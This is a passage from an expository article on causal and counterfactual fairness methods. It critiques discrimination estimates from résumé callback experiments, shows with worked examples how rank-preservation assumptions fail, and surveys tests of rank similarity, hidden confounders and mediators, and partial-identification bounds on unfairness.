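In the new analysis, the name is the protected attribute, the callback is the recorded decision and résumé quality is the auxiliary variable. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.61 percent of the decisions were unfair, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.85 to 2.36 percent. Employers called back only 8 percent of all résumés, so if all the unfair decisions were wrongful denials, employers rejected about a third of the Black-named applicants who deserved a callback.

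The auxiliary variable contributes almost nothing to this estimate. Under the other two assumptions, employers wrongly deny t − d of the Black-named applicants of a given kind and wrongly favour a − t of the White-named ones. Half of the résumés have each type of name, so the share of unfair decisions is

½(t − d) + ½(a − t) = ½(a − d).

The deserved rate t cancels out, leaving half of the 3.20-point gap in callbacks, or 1.60 points. Halving the gap's confidence interval of 1.68 to 4.73 points gives 0.84 to 2.37. Résumé quality matters only when the researchers divide the unfairness between denial and favour, or estimate what a particular applicant deserved.

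Using that division, Zhang and colleagues find that undeserved favour was close to zero for almost all applicants. Wrongful denial was also near zero for many, but one cluster of 100 to 200 applicants had rates of about 60 percent. Nearly all of them had applied to be sales representatives. The researchers suggest that jobs with a lot of customer contact leave more room for discrimination.

The original callbacks give little evidence of a special problem in sales. For sales representatives, the gap was 2.99 points, slightly below the overall gap, and Bertrand and Mullainathan found no statistically significant difference between occupations. The cluster may still be real, since it covers only some of the applicants for these jobs, but it may also be noise, because the method had to estimate four functions of twelve characteristics from about 390 callbacks. In *Racial Discrimination in the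 Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, Nunley, Pugh and colleagues (2015) provide better evidence about customer contact. They found more discrimination in jobs that require it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the applicants their method chose to call back with those chosen by other methods, allowing each method the same number of callbacks. Of the Black-named applicants their method selected, the unconstrained predictor rejected 65 percent and reweighting rejected 51 percent. They take this to suggest that other methods may miss deserving people. But nobody knows which of these invented applicants deserved a callback, so the disagreement does not show which method was right.

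### Did unfairness run in one direction?

In the experiment, 8.4 percent of the advertisements led to more callbacks for White-sounding names and 3.5 percent led to more for Black-sounding names. Employers who treat the names alike will sometimes, by chance, call back only an applicant with a Black-sounding name. In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) gave each employer separate probabilities of calling back applicants with White-sounding and Black-sounding names. They found that the results could arise even if no employer favoured Black-sounding names.

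In Nunley and colleagues' later data, the best estimates implied that at least 15 percent of employers did favour them, but Kline and Walters could not rule out sampling error (p = 0.12).

This supports one-sided unfairness among employers, but the method requires it in every decision. Suppose employers called back 1 percent of the Black-named applicants who didn't deserve it, whether from preference or carelessness. Judging by the callbacks White-named applicants received, about nine in ten applicants deserve none, so the share of unfair decisions would rise from 1.6 to about 2.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues report that their estimate is relatively insensitive to mild or moderate violations, but a violation of one percentage point is not mild when callbacks are so rare.

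### Is résumé quality a credible auxiliary variable?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the label "high quality" or "low quality" could not have influenced how unfairly employers behaved, because employers never saw it. But employers did see the résumé features that the label stood for. An e-mail address appeared on 92 percent of the higher-quality résumés and 3 percent of the lower-quality ones, and volunteering appeared on 79 percent and 3 percent, respectively. The analysis adjusts for volunteering and eleven other characteristics, but not for the e-mail address.

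If this argument were correct, the method would also fail. The formula needs quality to affect callbacks among otherwise similar applicants, which it could not do if employers saw no trace of it beyond the characteristics in the analysis. Since the method requires that employers could see some of an applicant's quality, the question is whether they wrongly rejected the same share of deserving Black-named applicants at both levels of quality.

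*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 36,880 applications from invented graduates. Braun and colleagues assigned credentials at random, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan had chosen résumés to suit each job. In jobs where employers can rely on verifiable criteria, a sales internship or programming skills narrowed the gap between White men and other applicants by about 4 percentage points, although the whole gap in these jobs was only about 2 points. In jobs that depend more on subjective judgement, the same credentials did not narrow the gap.

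A credential that closes the gap cannot be a valid auxiliary variable, because if employers wrongly reject a fixed share of deserving applicants, some gap must remain however good the credentials are. Braun and colleagues warn that their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a smaller effect, and the lack of narrowing in the other jobs is compatible with the assumption. Still, their results make it risky to assume that credentials leave discrimination unchanged across a mix of jobs.

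### Weaker returns to quality

Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a better résumé helped White-named applicants more:

| | Lower quality | Higher quality | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding names | 8.50 percent | 10.79 percent | 2.29 | 1.27 |
| Black-sounding names | 6.19 percent | 6.70 percent | 0.51 | 1.08 |

The smaller gain in percentage points fits the model. Higher quality makes more applicants deserving. If employers wrongly reject some of the additional deserving applicants with Black-sounding names, callbacks rise less for applicants with Black-sounding names than for those with White-sounding names.

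The callback ratios do not fit a fixed rate of wrongful denial, which would lower callbacks by the same proportion at both levels of quality. Higher quality should then multiply Black-named applicants' callbacks by at least 1.27. With the four callback rates, the formula gives deserved rates of 23 and 25 percent, more than twice what even the White-named applicants received. It also gives an impossible value of −19 percent for β, the share of undeserving White-named applicants whom employers called back. Zhang and colleagues' estimator does not allow a negative β, so their finding that undeserved favour was close to zero may only reflect that limit.

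This criticism is limited because the difference between 1.27 and 1.08 is well within sampling error, and because the model applies to applicants with the same characteristics, not to all applicants together. But Bertrand and Mullainathan's regressions, which adjust for most of the characteristics in the new analysis, show a similar pattern for e-mail addresses, the most obvious sign of quality that the analysis leaves out. Résumés with an address had a callback rate about 3 percentage points higher for White-sounding names and no higher for Black-sounding names. The model would require an increase of about 2 points for Black-sounding names. With standard errors of about 1 point, this is only suggestive evidence against the assumption about quality.

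Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some employers stop reading a résumé when they see a Black-sounding name, which could explain the pattern. Employers who throw such résumés away reduce callbacks by the same proportion at both levels of quality, as the model requires. Those who skim them and still call some applicants back violate this assumption, because they overlook the details that make a high-quality applicant deserving.

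A mixture of employers can also produce the pattern even if each one satisfies the assumption. Suppose that half of employers ignore quality, consider 8 percent of applicants deserving and treat everyone fairly. The other half consider 8 percent of lower-quality and 16 percent of higher-quality applicants deserving, but reject half of the deserving applicants with Black-sounding names. Overall, higher quality raises callbacks from 8 to 12 percent for White-sounding names and from 6 to 8 percent for Black-sounding names. The share of deserving applicants with Black-sounding names who get no callback rises from a quarter to a third, although no employer discriminates more against higher-quality applicants.

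Real employers differ in this way. Kline and Walters estimate that the standard deviation of the racial gap in callback probability across employers in the experiment is more than twice the average gap. The analysis accounts for an employer's city and the type of job, but not for how much that employer discriminates or cares about quality. A lender who pools files from several branches faces the same difficulty if the branches that give the most weight to payment records also refuse deserving women most often.

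## What goes wrong when ranks are not preserved

Ranks can also change when some employers discriminate more than others. If one woman works for a prejudiced employer and another for a fair one, their income order among women depends partly on where they work, and it might reverse if both were men. A lender who treats the woman who earns 45 as if she earned 60 assumes that such reversals never happen.

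### The size and direction of the error

The family of income models with correlation ρ shows what the assumption can cost. If a woman's income is U standard deviations above the women's mean, the incomes she might have as a man have mean 50 + 10ρU and standard deviation 10√(1 − ρ²). The rank formula gives her 50 + 10U, which is too high on average by

10 × (1 − ρ) × U.

The woman earning 45 has a U of 1. If ρ is 0.5, her expected income as a man is 55, so the lender's estimate of 60 is too high by 5 on average, and she would have only a 28 percent chance of reaching it. A woman earning 35 has a U of −1. The formula gives her 40, but her expected income as a man is 45, so the lender underestimates it by 5 on average.

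These errors cancel over the whole group, because U averages zero, and the average recovered income is 50, as it should be. The individual errors remain. The squared error averages 100 × [(1 − ρ)² + (1 − ρ²)], which simplifies to 200 × (1 − ρ), so the typical error (root mean square) is 10 × √(2(1 − ρ)). The last column of this table supposes that the lender approves women whose recovered income is at least 60:

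| ρ | Expected income of the woman on 45 | Her chance of reaching 60 | Typical error over all women | Approved women who would reach 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | certain | 0 | 100 percent |
| 0.9 | 59 | 41 percent | 4.5 | 73 percent |
| 0.5 | 55 | 28 percent | 10 | 39 percent |
| 0 | 50 | 16 percent | 14.1 | 16 percent |

When ρ is 0.5, the lender's typical error is the same as if he had ignored the women's incomes and assigned each woman the men's average of 50. Below 0.5, assigning the average is more accurate. His best estimate is 50 + 10ρU, which has a typical error of 8.7 when ρ is 0.5. But at that value the estimates are half as spread out as men's incomes, so 2 percent of women would have an estimate of 60 or more, compared with 16 percent of men. Unless ρ is 1, the most accurate estimates for individual women won't be distributed like the men's incomes.

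The direction of the error at the extremes does not depend on the normal curves. The woman who ranks first among women can only keep or lose that place under another rule, so the formula places her either correctly or too high. Likewise, it places the woman who ranks last either correctly or too low. In general, the errors favour women who rank high in their group and harm those who rank low.

The same error distorts estimates of how much discrimination cost each woman. According to the rank formula, the woman earning 45 lost 15 and the woman earning 35 lost 5. If ρ is 0.5, the expected loss is 10 for every woman. An auditor who assumes that ranks persist would report that discrimination hurts well-paid women most, although that pattern comes entirely from the assumption.

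### A lender with a fixed cut-off

Suppose the lender requires an income of 60 under the men's rule and has 1,000 women applicants. He approves the 159 who earn at least 45. If ρ is 0.5, about 63 of them would earn at least 60 as men and 96 would not. He also refuses about 96 women who would earn at least 60 as men, so he approves the right number of women but most of them are the wrong ones.

A lower cut-off does less damage. If the lender sets it at 50, he approves 500 women, 333 of whom would have qualified had they been men. Two thirds of these approvals are correct, compared with 39 percent at the higher cut-off. A lender or university that accepts only the best applicants therefore depends more on rank preservation than one that rejects only the weakest.

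### What holds even if the assumption is false

None of these mistakes shows up in the lender's approval rates. Plečko and Meinshausen distinguish two standards that help explain why. A predictor has population fairness if its predictions would have the same distribution whichever group everybody belonged to. It has strong counterfactual fairness if each person's prediction would be the same whichever group she belonged to, with her background terms held fixed. They prove that a predictor built on fairadapt's output has population fairness whether or not ranks persist. It also has strong counterfactual fairness if ranks persist, but generally not if they don't.

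The proof of the first part does not depend on what any particular woman would have earned. The program gives women's incomes the same distribution as men's, and any predictor the lender trains applies the same function to both, so its predictions for women and men also have the same distribution. With several variables, the program repeats this step in causal order, and the adjusted records have the distribution that would result from setting everyone's sex to male. The lender can compute that distribution without a coupling, as long as his graph is correct and nothing in it causes sex.

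If an analyst treats some variables as resolving, population fairness compares the groups with those variables set to the same values. That choice determines which familiar fairness test a predictor passes. With no resolving variables, it passes demographic parity. In Plečko and Meinshausen's examples with a single feature, treating the outcome as resolving gives equal error rates. Treating the feature as resolving gives equal repayment rates among people with the same score, provided the scores are accurate. All of these tests compare groups, so a program can pass them while giving every woman in the file the wrong income.

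Equal approval rates are therefore no evidence that the lender has recovered the unbiased world. In every row of the table above, he approves 16 percent of women and 16 percent of men. These rates are the same at any ρ, so he cannot use them to estimate it. Unequal rates would be more informative because they would indicate a wrong graph or poor estimates.

### Discrimination that varies within a group

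How far ρ might fall below 1 depends on whether discrimination affects everyone at the same rank equally. Suppose that two women would each earn 60 as men, but discrimination costs one of them 10 and the other 25, so they earn 50 and 35. The rank formula gives the first woman 70, which is 10 too much, and the second 40, which is 20 too little. Keeping ranks preserves any reordering that discrimination has already caused. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues value rank preservation for fairness because it prevents people from changing places under an intervention, but that is desirable only if they were in the right order to begin with.

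Discrimination can reorder people when some members of a group are easier to recognise than others, as in Favier and Calders' CV-screening example. They ask whether it would not be fair to raise the score of the man whose sex was harder to detect. This reordering happens among men, the favoured group, so men's incomes may be a biased standard even if men are the reference group. Among women, the same mechanism would spare those whose applications do not reveal their sex. Favier and Calders suggest that bias which does not follow people's ranking probably falls on those who resemble the stereotype of another group, and they ask whether fairness should consider how predictable someone's group is. A lender could try this, but would have to know how much being recognisable disadvantages a person.

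Employers may also hold back a group's most able members more than the rest, but this need not change anyone's rank within the group. In the running example, women's incomes are half as spread out as men's, so the best-paid women lose the most but can still keep their order. The order changes only if the penalty grows faster than the merit it is applied to. The penalty did not grow that fast in Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback data, because better résumés still helped Black-named applicants slightly, though less than White-named ones.

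An experiment by Natasha Quadlin comes closer to a reversal. Ohio State University's *High GPA could work against young women job hunters* reports that she sent pairs of applications for entry-level jobs, each pair from a man and a woman with similar academic records. Overall, employers called back men and women at about the same rate. Men's callbacks hardly depended on their grades, but women's fell when their grades were high. According to Fortune (2018), employers called back 16 percent of the men with the highest grades but only 9 percent of the women with the highest grades, a lower rate than for women with B grades. Among mathematics graduates with the highest grades, employers called back 25 percent of the men and 8 percent of the women.

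A program that kept the order of these women's callback rates would rank those with the best grades below those with B grades. Good grades would not have put them there under the rule that employers applied to men. The reversal may be limited to some fields, since Ohio State University reports the gap among applicants with the best grades for mathematics but not for business or English. Even a reversal in mathematics alone would change the order of women in a dataset that pools all three fields.

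The best evidence on differences between employers comes from Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest U.S. companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance that an employer would contact the applicant by 2.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation between companies of 1.9 points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Two equally good Black applicants could have quite different chances of being contacted, depending on where they applied.

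The results for sex are a bigger problem for the rank formula. Men and women were equally likely overall to hear from an employer, but the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between companies, because some favoured men and others favoured women. When two groups have the same distribution, the rank formula changes nobody's value. Applying it to the pooled data from these companies would therefore show no effect of sex on any applicant, although sex helped some applicants and hurt others.

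Industry explained about half of the variation between companies for both race and sex, while location explained little. Mortgage lending may be different, since Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues found a much larger racial difference in privilege scores in Louisiana than in New York county. A lender who pools such places and ranks all non-white applicants together will give too little to those from the places with the most discrimination.

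Ranking people within an industry or a state can reduce this problem. Workers may also escape prejudice by moving to companies that do not discriminate, an argument Kline and colleagues cite from Becker. Incomes would then vary less than callbacks. But the workers who manage to move are unlikely to be a random sample, so moving could also reorder people.

### How economists test whether ranks persist

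Economists can sometimes detect that ranks have changed, even though they never see the same person under two conditions. In *Testing for Rank Invariance or Similarity in Program Evaluation*, Dong and Shen (2015) test the weaker assumption of rank similarity. They illustrate it with a class of students and a class of their clones, who sit the same exam. A student and her clone will get different ranks on any one day because of luck, but over many repetitions they would have the same distribution of ranks.

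If rank similarity holds, people with the same recorded characteristics must have the same distribution of ranks with and without a treatment. The test estimates the distribution of outcomes in each condition, ranks everyone within their condition, and compares ranks between conditions for people who share characteristics such as age and schooling. If the distributions of ranks differ, neither rank similarity nor rank preservation holds.

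Passing the test does not confirm either assumption. Dong and Shen show that passing would establish rank similarity if people with the same recorded characteristics and the same rank also had the same unrecorded characteristics in both conditions, but they consider this requirement essentially untestable.

To run the test, researchers need a treatment assigned at random, or an instrument such as a random offer of training. They also need characteristics that predict people's ranks, since the test cannot detect a violation without them. The test is more likely to detect a violation in a larger sample. In one simulation with a randomly assigned treatment and a clear violation, a test at seven points of the distribution detected it in 29 percent of samples of 500 people and 91 percent of samples of 1,000. A test that compared only average ranks detected it in 10 and 21 percent, because the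 ranks had moved mainly in the lower part of the distribution.

Dong and Shen applied the method to a randomised trial of job training in the United States, using earnings over 30 months for 5,102 men and 6,102 women. They rejected rank similarity for both sexes. They found no violation when they used age, which training cannot change, as the outcome.

The joint tests overstate the evidence against rank similarity. For women, the larger one makes 1,544 comparisons and estimates their sampling error from 2,000 resamples. With so few resamples for so many comparisons, the statistic would be more than four times too large even if nobody's rank had changed. The tests at single points of the distribution make only about a hundred comparisons each, so this problem barely affects them. These tests rejected rank similarity at almost every point for men, and mainly at the lower end for women.

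In the trial, men's earnings at the 15th percentile were only $249 higher with training than without it, a difference well within sampling error. If training preserved ranks, it did almost nothing for the men at the bottom. If it changed their ranks, some of these men may have gained a good deal while others, who would have ranked higher without training, fell into their places.

Frandsen and Lefgren (2018), in *Testing Rank Similarity*, developed a related regression-based test and applied it to a Tennessee experiment with smaller school classes. They found systematic changes in rank that were large enough to matter in practice. Ranks can therefore shift after a few months of training or a change in class size. Being treated as a man for a whole career is a much larger change, so it is hard to assume that ranks would be preserved in that case.

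### Applying the tests to sex or race

To test the loan files in this way, the lender would have to use sex as the treatment and assume ignorability again. That assumption is even harder to justify for race, because families of different races differ in wealth and in where they live. He also has no instrument that could take the place of a random offer.

He must also compare people on characteristics that sex has not influenced, which rules out education, occupation and most of what banks record. Family wealth is one of the few characteristics that might qualify, and in the earlier example it was enough to refute rank preservation among all women.

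That result does not refute the assumption behind fairadapt, which ranks a woman only among women with the same direct causes. *Noncompliance in randomized control trials without exclusion restrictions* (2019) notes that both of these tests concern ranks in the whole population, so ranks may still persist among people with the same characteristics even if a test rejects. *Testing rank similarity in the local average treatment effects model* (Kim and Park, 2022) offers a test that compares ranks across groups of people who respond to different instruments. This test needs several instruments, or one with more than two values, and the lender has no instrument for sex or race.

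Even a perfect test of rank similarity would not reveal the error in the table of incomes, because every ρ in that table is compatible with rank similarity. The test can detect whether daughters of rich families, or women from one region, move systematically up or down in rank, but not reshuffling that is unrelated to anything in the files.

The tests apply better to experiments with invented applicants, where the researcher sets the grades and decides which name goes on which résumé. Quadlin's comparison of grades is an informal test of this kind, and the order of the women's callback rates did not match the men's. But a callback is a yes-or-no decision, so such an experiment can only rank types of résumé by how often employers respond to them. It cannot rank two women with the same résumé. It also measures only how employers respond to a name on paper, which is just one of the ways sex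 could have affected the income of the woman on 45.

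## Wrong causal graphs, hidden variables and bounds

Even if everyone would keep their rank, the lender can recover the wrong incomes. His graph may lack an arrow, his files may lack a variable through which sex affects income, or an unrecorded variable may influence several recorded ones. Where he cannot rule these problems out, he can still calculate a range for the answer.

### A missing arrow

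Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker repeated their simulation of loan applicants with one change: men and women now applied at different ages. Both adjustment methods still used the old graph, which has no arrow from sex to age, so they left age alone. On the unadjusted data, the average predicted chance of being a good risk was 0.1723 higher for men than for women. With the correct graph, both methods had brought the gap close to zero, but now part of it remained:

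| | Residual method | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|
| Average remaining gap | 0.0355 | 0.0557 |
| Middle 95 percent of runs | 0.0196 to 0.0509 | 0.0240 to 0.0877 |
| Average shortfall in women's predictions, compared with the true unbiased world | 0.0244 | 0.0547 |
| Rank correlation with the true unbiased world | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Runs in which a test told savings apart from the true unbiased world | 4 percent | 93 percent |

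The methods give a woman of 25 the loan amount and savings of a man of 25 who holds her rank. This makes men and women of the same age alike, but the women's ages still differ from the men's. If m(c) is the average prediction for a man of age c, the remaining gap is

average of m(c) over the men's ages − average of m(c) over the women's ages.

The gap favours men because the women in this simulation applied more often at ages with less favourable predictions. For example, if the men were five years older on average and each year added 0.7 percentage points to the prediction, the gap would be 3.5 points. If the women had applied more often at ages with more favourable predictions, the adjusted data would have favoured them. In general, the remaining gap has the same sign as the omitted path's effect, whatever the sign of the original gap.

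The rank correlation for the residual method was higher with the wrong graph (0.952) than with the right one (0.893). Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker explain that discrimination was greater in this simulation, so the people it harmed most were easier to find. A lender could not compute that correlation, but would see the gap in predictions and could look for a variable that differs between male and female applicants.

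It is less clear what he should do about age once he has found it. Sex does not change anyone's age, so an arrow from sex to age in loan files reflects who applies. If he replaced a 25-year-old woman's age with the age at the same rank among the men, he might record her as 30, though she would still be 25 in a world without discrimination. Resampling the applicants until the men's and women's ages match, as Plečko and Meinshausen did with the Adult data, seems more sensible.

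### A hidden mediator

Sex may affect an outcome through an unrecorded mediator, such as preparation for an exam. The lender could adjust the outcome directly, without accounting for preparation, by replacing each woman's score with the score at the same rank among men. Boustani and Bothmann (2026), in *Rank-Preserving Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Mediators*, show that this can remove the gap between the groups and still rank individuals in the wrong order.

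A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that exam scores follow these rules:

- women's score = 50 + 6P + 8L
- men's score = 60 + 15P + 8L

P is the background term for preparation and L is luck on the day. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each group, and both would stay the same if a woman had been a man. Women's scores then have mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and men's have mean 60 and standard deviation 17. Here are two women:

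| | P | L | Recorded score | Score at her rank among men | Score she would have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.25 | 58 | 73.6 | 77 |
| Beth | 0 | 1.5 | 62 | 80.4 | 72 |

Anna prepared better than Beth, who was luckier. Under the men's rule, good preparation is worth more and luck is worth the same, so Anna would have scored higher. The direct adjustment increases the effect of luck along with everything else, so Beth still scores higher. The women's adjusted scores still have exactly the same distribution as the men's, so no comparison between the groups would reveal the mistake. The typical error across all women is 7.4 points.

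As in the family wealth example, ranks persist at each step of the graph but not in the overall score. An analyst who had recorded preparation could adjust it first and recover both scores.

Boustani and Bothmann propose to infer the missing variable from proxies, which are recorded variables that reflect it. Their model, Causal Mediator Flows, combines two kinds of neural network. An autoencoder compresses a person's data into a short summary and can reconstruct the data from it. Here the summary represents the hidden mediator. A normalising flow turns a simple distribution, such as a normal curve, into a complicated one through reversible steps, so the model can work back from a person's data to their background term. The model then makes the adjustment arrow by arrow, first from the protected attribute to the inferred mediator and then from the mediator to the outcome.

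They report that modelling the hidden mediator improved the reconstruction of individual counterfactuals and gave useful warnings about uncertainty, both in preliminary simulations and in a study that ranks law students. The simulations are the better evidence because only the simulated data contain the true counterfactuals.

The approach also needs assumptions about the proxies. If teachers mark girls' homework more harshly, a model that treats homework marks as a fair measure of preparation will underestimate how much girls prepare. Models with hidden mediators also usually assume that researchers have recorded every shared cause. *RAPSEM* (Morelli, Faleh and Brandt, 2025) replaces this assumption with a form of rank preservation, which helps only if rank preservation is plausible.

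A mediator may also be measured in one population but not in another. Mhasawade and Chunara (2025), in *Disparate Effect Of Missing Mediators On Transportability of Causal Effects*, study what happens when researchers estimate the effect of a policy, such as building parks, in one population and apply the estimate to another. The estimate can be biased if nobody measured the mediator, such as physical activity, in the second population. A bank would face the same problem if it worked out an adjustment in a region with detailed records and used it in a region without them.

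### Hidden causes of several features

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, ask how unfair a predictor becomes if a hidden factor influences two or more of its inputs. They return to the law-school data, with a graph in which race affects college grades and entrance-test scores, and grades also affect test scores. Their method has five steps:

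1. Fit a model that assumes the errors in grades and test scores are independent, and train a predictor of first-year grades on those errors.
2. Choose a correlation p between the two errors, to represent the hidden factor, and refit the model with that correlation.
3. Use the refitted model to compute each student's grades and test score under another race.
4. Feed these counterfactual students to the original predictor.
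5. Average the squared difference between each student's actual and counterfactual predictions.

If the original model is right, the average is zero. The researchers repeat the calculation for a range of values of p and leave experts to judge which values are plausible.

On the law-school data, unfairness jumped as p moved away from zero, rose only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then climbed again. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones. At every value of p, unfairness stayed below the figures for two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that left it out. The comparison is not quite like for like, because for the ordinary predictors the researchers measured how far the predictions differed from the fair predictor's, not how they changed with a student's race.

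They found a similar curve in a 2014 survey of National Health Service staff in the United Kingdom, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, manager and organisation. With three features, they could not set every correlation to its maximum. For example, if one error is equally correlated with two others that are uncorrelated with each other, neither correlation can exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71. A computer therefore has to search for the worst permitted combination.

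These curves have a long flat stretch because hidden confounding can distort the estimated paths of race's effect without changing the total effect. Suppose that students of one race have college grades 4 points lower and test scores 5 points lower than other students. Each point of grades actually adds half a point to the test score, so 2 of the 5 points come through grades and 3 come directly from race. But a hidden factor, such as parents who pay for tutors, raises both grades and scores, so a regression estimates that each point of grades adds a full point. By that estimate, 4 points come through grades and only 1 comes directly from race. Under either account, changing a student's race changes grades by 4 points and the test score by 5, so the counterfactual student is the same.

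This cancellation holds even for nonlinear relationships, as long as the errors are additive, nothing hidden is related to race itself, and the fitted equations are flexible enough. The predictor then depends only on quantities that would stay the same under another race. The unfairness that Kilbertus and colleagues found therefore probably comes mostly from details of the fitting, such as the penalty on large coefficients. They suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first jump and numerical instability caused the last rise.

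A hidden factor matters much more if the analyst accepts some paths and rejects others. Suppose a university treats college grades as a resolving variable and wants to remove only the direct effect of race on the test. It should add 3 points to the disadvantaged students' scores, but if it relied on the regression, it would add 1.

Whether the hidden factor is related to race also matters. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, allow for hidden factors that are related to the protected attribute and also to the outcome, a mediator or a recorded confounder. They study average effects, divided into a direct effect, an indirect effect through mediators, and a spurious effect from shared causes.

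A number Γ limits the strength of the hidden factor. A Γ of 1 means there is no hidden confounding, while a Γ of 2 means that, among people with the same recorded confounders, any hidden trait may be up to twice as common in one group as in the other. For each Γ, the researchers derive the largest and smallest possible values of each effect. They then train a predictor so that even the worst of these values stays within a chosen limit.

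They tested this on simulated data with a hidden factor related to both the attribute and the outcome:

| Predictor | Bounds on the direct effect | Bounds on the indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Constraint that ignores hidden factors | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Constraint on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

Adding any constraint produced most of the improvement in the indirect effect. The worst-case constraint mainly reduced the direct effect, but there were only five runs, and the middle predictor's direct effect had a standard deviation of 0.05 across them. In a second study, of drug offenders in American prisons, an unconstrained model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the worst-case model predicted similar sentences for both. The guarantee holds only if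 Γ is large enough, which someone has to judge because it can't be determined from the data.

### How bounds arise

A lender who does not want to assume a value for p or Γ, or that ranks persist, can ask which answers his data rule out. Suppose a bank approves 40 percent of women and 60 percent of men, and that ignorability holds, so 60 percent of the women would have been approved as men. For a yes-or-no decision, there are only four kinds of women. If w is the share who would be approved only as women, the two approval rates determine the other three shares:

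| Kind of woman | Share | If w = 0 | If w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved either way | 0.4 − w | 40 percent | 0 percent |
| Approved only as a man | 0.2 + w | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Approved only as a woman | w | 0 percent | 40 percent |
| Refused either way | 0.4 − w | 40 percent | 0 percent |

No share can be negative, so w lies between 0 and 0.4. The outcome depends on sex for at least 20 percent of women and possibly for all of them. The probability that a woman the bank refused would have been approved as a man is (0.2 + w) / 0.6, which ranges from 1/3 to 1. If the lender assumes that no woman would lose her loan by being a man, w is 0 and the probability is 1/3. If he drops both this assumption and ignorability, he can infer nothing certain about the women from the men's approvals, and the probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

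More information can narrow the range considerably. Suppose half of the applicants have a clean payment record, and sex does not influence who has one. The bank approves 70 percent of women and 90 percent of men with a clean record, and 10 percent of women and 30 percent of men without one. The overall approval rates are still 40 percent for women and 60 percent for men, but w can now be at most 0.1 in either half. Between 20 and 40 percent of women would therefore have had a different outcome as men. The probability that a refused woman would have been approved as a man is at least 2/3 if she has a clean record, and between 2/9 and 1/3 if she does not.

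*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turns this reasoning into a general method. A person's background, however complicated, affects the outcome only through how the person would respond to each combination of causes. An outcome with one yes-or-no cause has four kinds of response, as in the table. With two such causes there are 16, and with three there are 256. A computer searches for the largest and smallest unfairness possible under any mix of these kinds that fits the data. The method needs the causal graph but allows hidden common causes, and it can examine any chosen set of paths. Because the number of kinds grows so quickly, the method suits problems with a few variables and a few values each.

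### Bounds on a predictor's unfairness

A lender may also want bounds for a particular predictor. In *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (2019), Wu, Zhang and Wu ask how a predictor would treat people who share a recorded profile if they were members of the other group. They assume the graph is known and no hidden factor influences more than one variable. In their setting, the answer is unidentifiable if the profile includes anything that sex affects and that affects the prediction.

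Suppose a model looks at sex and at whether an applicant has a permanent job, which sex influences. It approves applicants at these rates:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No permanent job | 25 percent | 35 percent |
| Permanent job | 70 percent | 80 percent |

A woman without a permanent job might or might not have had one as a man. Her chance of approval as a man is therefore between 35 and 80 percent, which means that being a woman lowers her chance by 10 to 55 percentage points. If the lender tolerates a difference of up to 5 points, the model is certainly unfair to her. For a woman with a permanent job, being a woman could raise her chance by up to 35 points or lower it by up to 10, so the range doesn't show whether the model is fair to her. If both ends of a range were within 5 points of zero, the model would certainly meet the lender's standard.

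These bounds don't use the share of men who have permanent jobs. If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women have one, then by the earlier calculation, the probability that a woman without a permanent job would have had one as a man is at least 1/3. Her chance of approval as a man is at least 50 percent, and being a woman lowers her chance by between 25 and 55 percentage points. *PC-Fairness* uses this kind of information, which helps explain why it gives tighter bounds.

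Wu, Zhang and Wu also repair unfair predictors. They change some decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to alter as few decisions as possible while keeping every bound within the tolerance. They report that in experiments their method met the standard and kept high accuracy, while the three kinds of predictor that Kusner and colleagues proposed either failed to meet it or lost a lot of accuracy.

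However, the guarantee can severely limit the information the model can use. If the profile in the example includes the job, the model has to treat each woman almost the same as both men with a permanent job and men without one. Men with and without permanent jobs must then have nearly equal approval rates, so the model can hardly use the job at all. With a strict tolerance, the lender's model is close to the predictor that uses only facts sex does not influence.

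### How wide the bounds are on real data

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use an algorithm to find possible causal graphs instead of requiring a known graph at the start. The algorithm tests which variables are independent of each other and finds the graphs that fit, including graphs with hidden common causes. The researchers then exclude graphs that contradict common knowledge, such as any in which a criminal record influences a person's age.

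For the remaining graphs, a second algorithm draws thousands of causal models that are consistent with the data and computes the unfairness in each. It can represent a hidden variable with a limited number of states, because further states would not affect the data or the answer. With four yes-or-no variables, 17 states are enough. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the computed values.

In a simulation with 50,000 people and four yes-or-no variables, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. The simulated world had no hidden common causes, but the first algorithm could not rule them out, so the intervals had to allow for them.

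The researchers then examined COMPAS, the American program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, and asked what affects the chance of a score above 5. These are their 95 percent intervals, in percentage points:

| Attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 by the graph | 0 by the graph | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Age | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
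| Sex | 0 by the graph | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

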